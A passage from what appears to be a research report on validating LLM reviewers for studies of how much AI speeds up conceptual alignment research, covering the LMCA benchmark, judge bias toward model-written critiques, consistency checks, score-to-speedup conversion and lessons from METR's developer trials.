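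Only the product of strength and centrality is useful for comparing raters, because two experts may split the same critique differently. One may see a weak attack on a central claim where the other sees a strong attack on a minor one, and both can be reasonable. The overall rating starts from this product and is then adjusted for insight, clarity and errors, so a complete refutation in a confused, error-ridden text might get 0.5.

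One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The argument's first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thought that nobody had any moral obligations could accept it. Another critique opens with the same sentence but objects to premise 2. To call all of her beliefs true, including her moral ones, is to claim that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, so the moral content comes in there. Three experts gave the first critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, and the second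 between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9:

| Dimension | What it measures | Experts | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true | 0 to 0.2 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
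| Dead weight | The share that contributes nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that premise 1 "is grammatically descriptive", but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in" moral content through the content of the belief. The rest of the reasoning mostly restated the critique approvingly. Opus 4 never tested whether a person could accept premise 1 and reject every moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict with very little thought. They found that prompts with worked examples prevented only some of these failures.

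Opus 4 agreed with the experts on four of the seven dimensions, including clarity and dead weight, where AI assistance would probably help most. A reviewer with this weakness could give an assisted paper a high score for being clear and focused without noticing that its main objection targets the wrong premise.

The rubric also bases a critique's strength on its reasons, regardless of how confidently it states them, so "X may not hold" and "X is wrong" get the same strength if the reasons are the same. LLM reviewers of conference papers penalised hedged versions of the same paper. A speedup study could give the rubric's rule to both its experts and its LLM reviewer, but it would need to check that the reviewer follows it.

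### Measuring how closely a model follows the experts

The main measure in the 2025 paper is the weighted pairwise ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the model's loss is

- 0 if it puts them in the same order as the expert
- the gap between the expert's two ratings if it reverses the order
- half of that gap if it rates them equally.

The error is the loss averaged over all pairs of critiques for a position, and then over positions. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The model reverses only the first two, for a loss of 0.4 (the gap between the expert's ratings), so its error on this position is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Weighting by the gap makes sense because reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 may not be a mistake.

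Over 856 pairs, random scores had an error of 0.173 against Emery Cooper's ratings. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, and Opus 4 had 0.099. Random guessing should lose half of the average gap within a pair, so that gap is about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore lost about 23% of what a model would lose by getting every pair backwards. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. It slightly lowered Opus 4.1's error and raised Sonnet 4's, but both changes were within the margin of error.

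This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss serious mistakes. If a model gave the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.95 and the bad one 0.9, its loss on the pair would be zero. That would be harmless in a study that only needed to rank the two critiques, but in a study that averages scores over each arm, a worthless critique would count as an excellent one.

Mean squared error does punish such mistakes, but it has a different flaw. Only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than a rule that ignores the critique and always answers with the dataset's average, a bit over 0.3. This sounds damning, and mostly isn't. If the model's ratings and the experts' have the same variance and correlate at r, then

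mean squared error = (difference between their averages)² + 2 × variance × (1 − r)

Suppose the experts' ratings average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Always answering 0.3 gives a mean squared error of 0.09. A model whose ratings have the same standard deviation and correlate with the experts' at 0.7, but average 0.5, has an error of 0.04 + 0.054 = 0.094. That is worse than the constant, even though only the model can tell critiques apart. Subtracting 0.2 from all its ratings would reduce its error to 0.054. Squared error can also penalize a model for giving ratings that are too extreme, because a judge that is often wrong scores better by keeping its ratings near the middle.

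To compare models with human raters, Cooper and colleagues use a third measure that draws on every dimension:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

where each term stands for the absolute difference between two raters. If the expert could hardly understand the critique, only the overall and clarity ratings count. Opus 4's loss on the bad critique, measured against Cooper's ratings, is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73. These are average losses against Cooper's first ratings:

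| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5's loss was 28% to 50% larger than a second expert's. Some of that gap may come from GPT-5 using the scale differently rather than judging worse, because this loss, unlike the ranking error, counts a uniform shift in scores as disagreement. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance. GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

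### What hours of discussion did and didn't settle

The second raters' losses include careless mistakes and misreadings as well as real differences of opinion. To separate the errors from the disagreements, Cooper and colleagues ran a rating test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all 52, a fifth rated 43, and a sixth rated 23. They worked without seeing each other's ratings, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing the results. They were instructed to change a rating only if they had missed a consideration, and never merely because others disagreed.

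Using the same combined loss, the experts' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The experts' figures are slightly too low because each expert's own rating is part of the average. With four raters, an expert's distance from the average of the other three is a third larger than the distance from the average of all four, which would put the post-discussion figures at roughly 0.08 to 0.09. GPT-5's loss was still about twice as large.

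Rechecking ratings helped nearly as much as input from other people. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. A study that can't hold long meetings could at least ask its experts to recheck their ratings after a few days.

The discussion brought almost all of the large disagreements down to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters agreed on how strong a critique was although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This is only an anecdote, but it is exactly what the approach needs to be possible. Three large disagreements remained:

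- Raters interpreted one text differently, and each found the other reading implausible.
- One critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removes them at birth, to show that a lack of means can itself be a lack of freedom. The overall ratings ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison.
- Another critique objected to forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods on the ground that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave it anything from 0.13 to 0.70, because they disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account.

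Most of the initial disagreements also came from different interpretations, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs. A speedup study could avoid some of these disagreements by requiring participants to state their main conclusion in one sentence and list their assumptions. Experts would then be less likely to read the same work as making different arguments and rate it on that basis.

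However, the LMCA raters all took part in the same discussion, unlike the separate pairs in TASTE, so their final agreement doesn't show that another group would have reached similar ratings.

The dataset also makes models' agreement with Cooper look better than it is. She rechecked her biggest disagreements with the strongest LLM raters and corrected her ratings where she had made a mistake. Even if every correction was right, this removes mistakes that lowered the models' agreement with her, but not mistakes they share with her. The comparison with second raters avoids this problem by using her original ratings.

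### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The 2026 index combines LMCA with two other benchmarks:

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, and DTBench tests reasoning about decision theory. Each score runs from 0 (guessing) to 100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings.

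Cooper and colleagues put LMCA's noise ceiling at about 85, which implies a reliability of about 0.72 for the ratings, more than twice the 0.327 of a single ICLR reviewer. That is high for philosophy, though it partly reflects how widely the critiques vary in quality, from worthless to decisive.

With ceilings of 85, 100 and 100, the highest attainable index is about 91. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. The index's website lists scores for newer models.

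The LMCA score is more relevant than the index for choosing an LLM reviewer. Opus 5's index of 73.6 could come from an LMCA score as low as 56, if its scores on the other two benchmarks were perfect. Based on the index alone, its correlation with the experts could be anywhere from that level to near the ceiling.

A score on the AI safety items alone would be better still. A model could judge arguments about free will well because its training data includes a lot of writing on the subject, but lack comparable background for a new argument about oversight. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced an early version of the dataset, only a small minority of items concerned AI safety or decision theory, though the team planned to add more.

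### Do LLM reviewers overrate bad arguments by models?

LMCA provides some of the most direct evidence of differential bias in conceptual work, because experts have rated both human-written and model-written critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, describes an experiment in which Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, was asked to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, instead of using the digit the model produced. If the model put 50% on 7, 30% on 8 and 20% on 5, the rating would be 6.9. This calculation gives the same result every time, so it removes run noise without repeated runs, but it does not remove persistent error.

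They then trained the model to place its probability near the expert's rating. For each of five splits of the data, they trained it on one set of critiques (343 in the split they report in detail) and tested it on the rest. Training reduced the ranking error in all five splits and closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8.

The table shows what happened in one test set to critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, with the model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

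| Worthless critiques | Number | Average before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model gave top marks to about 17 of the 58 worthless model-written critiques, but to 4 of the 42 worthless human-written ones. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. If a speedup study used this model for its review scores, and AI assistance led people to submit more arguments that sound plausible but are empty, the scores would not show the harm.

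The size of the difference is less certain. When Cooper and colleagues built LMCA, they selected model-written critiques that LLM judges disagreed on, and some that the judges rated highly. The worthless critiques in the dataset were therefore partly selected for fooling models. This selection didn't target Qwen in particular, but it probably increased the difference.

The fall to 0% does not show that the bias is gone, because with 58 critiques the true rate could still be about 5%. More seriously, the bias may have changed direction. Model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong. A judge could learn to recognise who wrote a critique and rate it accordingly. As an invented example, suppose half the critiques are by models, with an average expert rating of 0.15, and half are by humans, with an average of 0.45, and that all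 the ratings together have a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge that recognised only the source would correlate with the experts at 0.5. In a speedup study, that judge would give AI-assisted work lower scores regardless of its quality.

Two further tests bear on this. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not simply memorised phrases. Translation into Mandarin gave a murkier result, with the trained judge doing worse than the untrained one in two of the five splits. This may be because the researchers stopped training too early. On one split, they continued for twelve passes through the data instead of three:

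| Ranking error on the test critiques | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

A judge that relied mainly on English phrasing should not improve this much in Mandarin. Rewording also hardly changed the ratings even before training, which suggests that phrasing was not the main reason the untrained model overrated bad critiques. But rewording and translation preserve a critique's structure and the kind of objection it makes, and the judge could still use either to identify the author. A more convincing test would check whether the trained judge underrates good model-written critiques.

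A few hundred expert ratings can improve an LLM reviewer considerably, but the ratings used for this can't also serve as held-out judgments for testing or correcting it. In a field with few expert ratings, correcting the reviewer's scores should take priority over improving the reviewer.

### Checks that need no expert labels

A model's answers can contradict one another, and then at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. ACCoRD turns this into a benchmark. It asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or preferences and checks whether they fit together. For example, A can't be less likely than A and B together:

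P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% probability that some company will deploy a deceptive system, and another copy gives 40% that a company will deploy one and a regulator will catch it. A non-expert can see that these estimates are inconsistent, because the second event can't be more likely than the first. A model generated nearly 14,000 such consistency constraints, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked by hand.

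Consistency is necessary for good judgment but far from sufficient. A model that answered 50% to everything would satisfy the constraint above, and a model with a coherent but false picture of AI risk might satisfy every such constraint. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, acknowledges that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model's evaluations agree with its own earlier use of a concept, but a model that consistently misunderstood the concept would also score well.

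*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether language models have degrees of belief at all. If they don't, it is unclear why the laws of probability should apply to them. This matters less for an LLM reviewer, because a study uses the numbers the model reports, and contradictory numbers are a poor measure whether or not they reflect beliefs.

Researchers can also test review scores for consistency directly, by editing a text in a way that should have a known effect. The LMCA rubric implies several such tests:

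| Edit to a critique | Effect under the rubric |
|---|---|
| State the same reasons more or less confidently | Strength stays the same |
| Add that most philosophers agree | Strength stays the same |
| Add a false claim that the argument doesn't need | Correctness falls, but damage stays the same |
| Add a paragraph on an irrelevant subject | Dead weight rises, but damage stays the same |
| Replace the reasons with a remark that the claim is unjustified | Strength usually falls sharply |

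The last edit, planting a flaw, is probably the best label-free check for whole papers, because the researchers know the edited version is worse. They can delete a premise that the conclusion needs, change the meaning of a key term halfway through, or replace an answer to an objection with one that misses the point. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument are a good model, since moving the complaint from one premise to the other turns a decisive critique into a worthless one without changing its tone.

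For a speedup study, the researchers should plant the same kinds of flaws in papers from both arms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting a key premise lowers the average score by 1.2 points in unassisted papers but by only 0.5 in assisted ones, and that the drop varies between papers with a standard deviation of 1. With 30 papers per arm, the difference of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.26, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This would mean the reviewer is less sensitive to missing premises in assisted papers, perhaps because fluent prose makes the gap harder to notice, and will tend to overrate assisted papers that really have this flaw.

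Equal drops in score would be reassuring only about the planted flaws. A planted flaw is usually in one place and slightly inconsistent with the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find. A real flaw in a conceptual paper may be a framing that seems natural throughout but excludes the most important possibility. There is also no correct size for the drop, so the test can't put scores on the experts' scale. Someone competent also has to confirm that the edit made the paper worse, because removing a premise the argument didn't need does no damage.

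Pairs can also come from texts whose relative quality is already known. A study could compare a draft with the version its author wrote after answering a serious objection, or a complete argument with one that leaves out the hardest step. The better text will usually be longer and more polished, so a reviewer that rewards length would also score it higher. Pairs are more informative when the better version is shorter, such as an essay before and after an editor removed its bad arguments, but these are harder to find.

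Some questions in contested fields have correct answers, and DTBench uses them. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second, smaller sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it predicted that you would take the box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the box, because that choice is good evidence that the money is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is inside. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but a question about what either theory recommends has a correct answer.

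DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers. Epoch AI reports that guessing scores about 40%. Claude Fable 5 scores 98%, so the benchmark can still rule out a weak reviewer but no longer separates the best ones. Its other 130 questions record which decision theory a model favours. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that an answer to these may agree with either theory, both or neither. They don't belong in an accuracy score, but they can help show whether the LLM reviewer and the AI assistant lean towards the same theory. If they do, the assistant may steer papers towards conclusions the reviewer favours. Researchers can check for this by having the reviewer score arguments of the same form for each theory.

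A study should run all these checks before using any expert time, because each can disqualify a reviewer with little effort. However, passing them does not show that a reviewer agrees with experts about what makes a conceptual paper good.

### What a labelled set of conceptual research would need

LMCA is the best available template for such a set, but Cooper rated 99% of the critiques in both editions, so a high score mostly shows that a model can predict her ratings. The other raters are close collaborators who used the same rubric, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. A set for speedup studies should have at least two independent ratings for a good share of its items, and some of the raters should be researchers who did not help write the rubric and who disagree about the field's main questions.

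The validation set should also contain whole research outputs. A critique in LMCA attacks a position, usually on a single point. A conceptual paper may define a problem, make a dozen connected arguments and answer several objections, and a reader has to judge which of them matter. A reviewer that rates single arguments well may still be poor at judging a whole paper.

One option would be to collect the best critiques of each paper, rate how much they weaken it, and give the paper a high score if it holds up. This uses judgments that experts can make reliably, but on its own it would reward papers that claim very little. The LMCA rubric makes this worse because it rates a critique largely against whichever plausible reading of the position is least favorable to the critique, so a vague paper is hard to criticize effectively. Experts would also need to rate how much each paper establishes.

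Originality also needs its own rating. Under the LMCA rubric, experts must rate a critique as if it were new, even if they have heard it many times. That makes sense for measuring an argument's strength, but repeating a well-known argument is not research. An AI assistant trained on the literature can produce any number of familiar objections, and a score based on strength alone would count them all as progress.

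The validation set should include AI-assisted and unassisted work on the same questions, with good and bad examples of each, so that an LLM reviewer can't score well by guessing which work was assisted. Researchers should report the reviewer's agreement with experts separately for assisted and unassisted work. They should also keep the texts and ratings private to avoid contamination, as Redwood Research largely does with LMCA.

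Rating a short critique takes an expert 5 to 15 minutes, and rating a whole paper takes much longer. But once experts have read a paper, rating five critiques of it might add only an hour. A set of 60 papers would then also yield 300 rated critiques, enough for a fairly detailed test of the LLM reviewer's judgment of arguments, although critiques of the same paper are not fully independent.

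## How does a score difference become a speedup estimate?

Suppose an LLM reviewer has passed every check so far, and it scores assisted papers half a point higher than unassisted ones after the same 20 hours of work. A speedup is a ratio of times, so converting this difference in quality into a speedup requires estimating how much longer the unassisted researchers would have needed to raise their own scores by half a point. The more slowly their papers improve with extra work, the more time the AI has saved.

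### Converting points into hours

A study can measure this by giving its unassisted participants different amounts of time. The researchers might randomly assign them 20, 40 or 80 hours, have the same reviewer score every paper, and fit a curve of average score against hours. The assisted papers' average score then corresponds to some number of unassisted hours, and

speedup factor = (unassisted hours that give the same average score) / (assisted hours)

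The simplest curve assumes that each doubling of hours adds the same number of points, b:

average unassisted score = a + b × log₂(hours)

If the assisted papers are g points ahead at equal hours, the unassisted researchers need g/b doublings to catch up, so

speedup factor = 2^(g/b)

To use invented numbers, if each doubling of time spent adds 0.5 points and the gap is 0.5 points, the estimated speedup is a factor of 2. But if 0.3 points of the gap come from differential bias, only 0.2 points are real, and the factor falls to 2^0.4, or about 1.3. The same bias would make an assistant that saved no time appear to speed people up by a factor of about 1.5.

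The speedup factor depends only on the ratio g/b, so a reviewer that halves every difference in quality doesn't distort it, because it halves both the gap and the slope. Many LLM reviewers compress the scale in this way, which gives the conversion an advantage over reporting a raw gap. However, the conversion doesn't remove a bias towards style, which may not shrink with the differences in quality. If compression reduces the slope from 0.5 to 0.25 points per doubling, a style bias that stays at 0.3 points inflates the factor by 2.3 instead of 1.5. The gap and the curve must also be on the same scale, so researchers who correct the gap with expert ratings need some expert ratings for the curve too.

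Taking snapshots of each 80-hour project after 20 and 40 hours would be cheaper than running separate groups, but it would probably make the curve too steep. Someone with 80 hours may spend the first 20 reading, and so have less to show at that point than they would have with a 20-hour deadline. A curve that is too steep makes the speedup look too small. The longest time budget also needs to exceed the hours it would take to match the assisted papers' scores without AI, or the researchers will have to extend the curve beyond their data.

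Even without bias, the estimate is imprecise. Suppose a study has 90 assisted papers from 20-hour projects and 30 unassisted papers at each of the three budgets, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within each group. If the estimated slope is 0.5 and the estimated speedup factor is 2, the 95% interval for the factor runs from about 1.25 to 3.2.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports a study without these comparisons, which limits what its results can show. Twelve researchers did AI-assisted tasks in a 100-minute session, with no unassisted group and no independent quality scores. The paper presents its results only as hypotheses and recommends that later studies vary the time budget, include a no-AI condition and have someone else assess the quality of the research.

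### Flat curves and ceilings

The formula becomes unreliable when the slope b is close to zero. If each doubling adds 0.1 points, a gap of 0.3 points implies a factor of 8 and a gap of 0.5 implies a factor of 32. When the interval for b includes zero, the speedup estimate has no upper limit.

A flat curve may mean that the LLM's scores don't reflect improvements that experts can see, in which case the study needs a different reviewer. It may also mean that more time doesn't improve the papers. This is plausible for conceptual alignment work, where a paper may depend on an idea that another 40 hours won't reliably produce. If more time doesn't help, the study should report the difference in quality and make no claim about speed.

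A ceiling on scores causes a similar problem. A reviewer that never scores above 7 will give a 7 to both a good 40-hour paper and an excellent 80-hour one. If most assisted papers also get a 7, their average corresponds to a wide range of unassisted hours. If the assisted average is higher than anything the unassisted participants reached in 80 hours, researchers can report only that the speedup factor is probably above 4.

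### Working until the output is good enough

A study can instead fix the quality and measure the time. Participants work until their output meets a standard, and the ratio of average times is the speedup factor, so the study needs no curve. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, used this design. Programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues cite a 56% speedup from the trial and explain that participants could see the automatic tests their code had to pass. They add that such a task is unlike most software development, and that AI tools may have an unfair advantage on it because their training data probably contains many similar programs.

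A research paper has no such tests, so somebody has to decide when it is good enough. Experts would take days to respond. An LLM reviewer could respond in minutes, but participants could then resubmit until they passed by luck. Suppose a paper needs a 6 to pass, its average score over many runs would be 5.5, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The paper has a 16% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 58% chance of passing at least once in five. Assisted participants can make small changes and resubmit faster, so their arm would benefit more from lucky passes.

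Holding quality fixed doesn't remove differential bias either. If a reviewer gives assisted papers an extra 0.3 points, they meet the standard while their quality is still 0.3 points below it. If unassisted and assisted papers both gain 0.5 points per doubling, this bias multiplies the speedup estimate by 1.5, as before.

Participants who never reach the standard can bias the speedup estimate. Suppose eight of ten unassisted participants finish in 30 hours on average, and two are still working when the study stops them at 60. Assisted participants all finish, in 20 hours on average. Dropping the two gives a speedup of 30/20, or 1.5. Counting them at 60 hours gives 1.8, which is still too low because both needed more than 60 hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, accounts for these unfinished times.

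Fixed time is the better design for a study that relies on review scores, because the researchers can score everything in one batch at the end and no participant needs access to the reviewer.

### What happened in METR's developer trials

METR's trials fixed the quality by requiring work that the developers' own projects would accept. For the few changes in the first trial that the projects never accepted, Becker and colleagues filled in the missing review times with the average for the same arm. The later trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. These are the results, with the change in time also expressed as a speedup factor:

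| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Developers had to list their tasks before the coin flip, but they could choose which ones to list. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that were assigned to be done without AI.

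Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, documentation or tests differed between the two conditions, so the time ratio no longer compared equal work. METR is considering setting the same task for everyone, running shorter and better-paid experiments, and randomising developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers makes it harder for them to hold back individual tasks, but it reduces statistical power and makes refusals to take part more of a problem. A study of 20-hour research projects will probably have to accept those drawbacks, since few people will do several projects.

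METR has since published other kinds of evidence, which give larger numbers and are harder to interpret. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but increased the value of what they produced by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR (2026) also analyzed coding transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on AI-assisted tasks, which it treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

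Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code changes, with each document or code change taking an hour. AI halves the time per code change, so the engineer now makes eight a day instead of four. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a speed gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed gain of 50%. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by 41%. METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the two speed gains.

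The research brief therefore affects what a speedup study measures. Briefs based on projects that people did before AI will tend to give the lower figure. Studies get the higher one if they let assisted participants choose a project that suits AI and then ask how long it would have taken without AI. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. An elaborate dashboard for a minor result is an example, and an LLM reviewer might well reward it.

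METR's most recent report, from 5 November 2026, covers AI use inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores have been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), while staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the self-reports very weak evidence, and warns that the benchmark index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the gain. The 1.9 figure describes a whole company's progress on benchmarks, so it doesn't estimate how much faster a safety researcher works.

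### More papers reduce noise and leave bias alone

Random error in the scores makes a study larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

papers per arm = 16 × (standard deviation of quality)² / (gap² × reliability)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects quality, not the intraclass correlation, which also includes persistent error. For a gap of half a standard deviation in quality, the numbers are:

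| Reliability | Papers per arm, 5% threshold | Papers per arm, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.70 | 90 | 152 |
| 0.50 | 126 | 213 |
| 0.33 | 190 | 323 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for new causal claims. This threshold increases the required sample by about 70%. Most existing studies are too small to meet that requirement. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median sample of 110 participants, or 55 per arm, which would be too few even with perfect scores.

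When there is differential bias, a larger sample makes a false result more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose AI has no effect, scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reviewer gives assisted papers an extra 0.3 points. A study with 50 papers per arm would find a significant benefit 32% of the time, and a study with 200 per arm would find one 85% of the time.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, shows how a similar error affects a speedup estimate based on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a research speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code gives 2.3 to 2.7. But AI may also write longer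 code for the same functionality. If it writes 1.83 times as much, a very rough estimate from METR's first trial, the range falls to 1.8–2.1. More data on the amount of code would not reveal this error, just as more review scores would not reveal a preference for polish.

### What grading costs

The table assumes a study with 120 papers per arm. An expert needs three hours per paper at $150 an hour, and the LLM reviewer scores each paper five times at $4 a review, which is a high estimate. Ratings and scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier invented example, and they correlate at 0.62, as GPT-5's scores did with average ratings at ICLR. The last column also assumes a measured gap of 0.5 points and a known slope of 0.5 points per doubling.

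| Grading | Cost | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for a measured factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate all 240 papers | $108,000 | 0.19 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| LLM reviewer only | $4,800 | 0.19 | 1.2 to 3.4, ignoring bias |
| Experts rate 40 papers, no LLM | $18,000 | 0.47 | 0.6 to 7.3 |
| LLM reviewer plus 40 expert ratings | $22,800 | 0.39 | 0.7 to 5.8 |
| LLM reviewer plus 120 expert ratings | $58,800 | 0.25 | 1.0 to 3.9 |

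The LLM reviewer alone seems to give a precise estimate at low cost only because its interval leaves out the main source of error. Correcting it with 40 expert ratings gives a better estimate than the experts' ratings alone, but the result is still compatible with anything from a considerable slowdown to a nearly sixfold speedup. The 120 ratings in the last row provide most of the benefit of rating everything, at a little over half the cost.

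Grading is also a small part of the budget. At 20 hours per paper, the participants would cost $720,000 at the $150 an hour that METR first paid, or $240,000 at the $50 it paid later. A study that can afford this can probably also afford $108,000 for 720 hours of expert grading, if it can find the experts. An LLM reviewer therefore saves the most money when the research is happening anyway, such as when a company randomly assigns AI access among its own staff, or when there are many short outputs to grade.

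### Threats from the study itself

Participants who know that an LLM will score their work can tailor their writing to it, so the researchers should keep the model and prompt secret and give both arms only the criteria that the experts will use. They can also score the work with a second LLM, from another company and with a different prompt, that was not used in any pilot work. If the score gap between the arms is much smaller under the second LLM, participants may have tailored their writing to the first.

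Participants also know which arm they are in. Those without AI may put in less effort because they resent the restriction. They may also use AI anyway, which would pull the estimated factor towards 1. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The researchers can then check how the result changes without those who admitted it. Their main analysis should still include everyone in their assigned arm, because rule-breakers may differ from the rest.

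Leaving out unfinished projects can hide or reverse a result. Suppose a study has 50 people per arm. In the assisted arm, 48 people hand in papers, which score 6.0 on average. In the unassisted arm, 40 do, and their papers average 5.9. The gap is 0.1 points, which at 0.5 points per doubling is a factor of 1.15. If the missing papers would all have scored 4, the true gap is 0.4 points and the factor is 1.7. It is better to score whatever exists at the deadline, however rough, and to report the result under several assumptions about anything still missing.

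Checks on submissions can create the same gap in the data. For the human baseline in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers chose the failure they were most confident they could mitigate, and every idea had to pass a series of quality checks to be accepted. This is reasonable for a strong baseline, but in a speedup study the same checks would remove the worst work from both arms, and probably more from the arm without an assistant to fill in missing sections.

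Blind grading doesn't help if time is measured differently in the two arms. *Dr. Claw* (2026) tested a research workspace with seven PhD participants, and blind raters scored each stage of the work from 1 to 5. Software logged the time participants spent with the new tool, but for the other conditions they recalled how long tasks from the past month had taken. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speedup, so errors of memory could easily be as large as the effect. The times for the experiment stage also excluded the time that models spent running, which is sensible for measuring human labour, but a team waiting for a result also cares about elapsed time.

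Finally, the value of some outputs only becomes clear later. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Safety research has more steps between output and effect, since a paper's results still have to replicate and change what AI developers do. Researchers could ask experts to rate a random subset of a study's papers again after a year, when they know which results held up. Until then, the study has only measured how fast people produce papers that look good to a reviewer when they finish.

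Even a correct speedup estimate for researchers overstates the speedup of a research programme that also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough model in which the rate of progress grows with researcher speedup to the power of 0.55, so researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make the programme 1.8 times as fast. Conceptual work needs little computing power, so its speedup should shrink less.

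### A validation plan, in order

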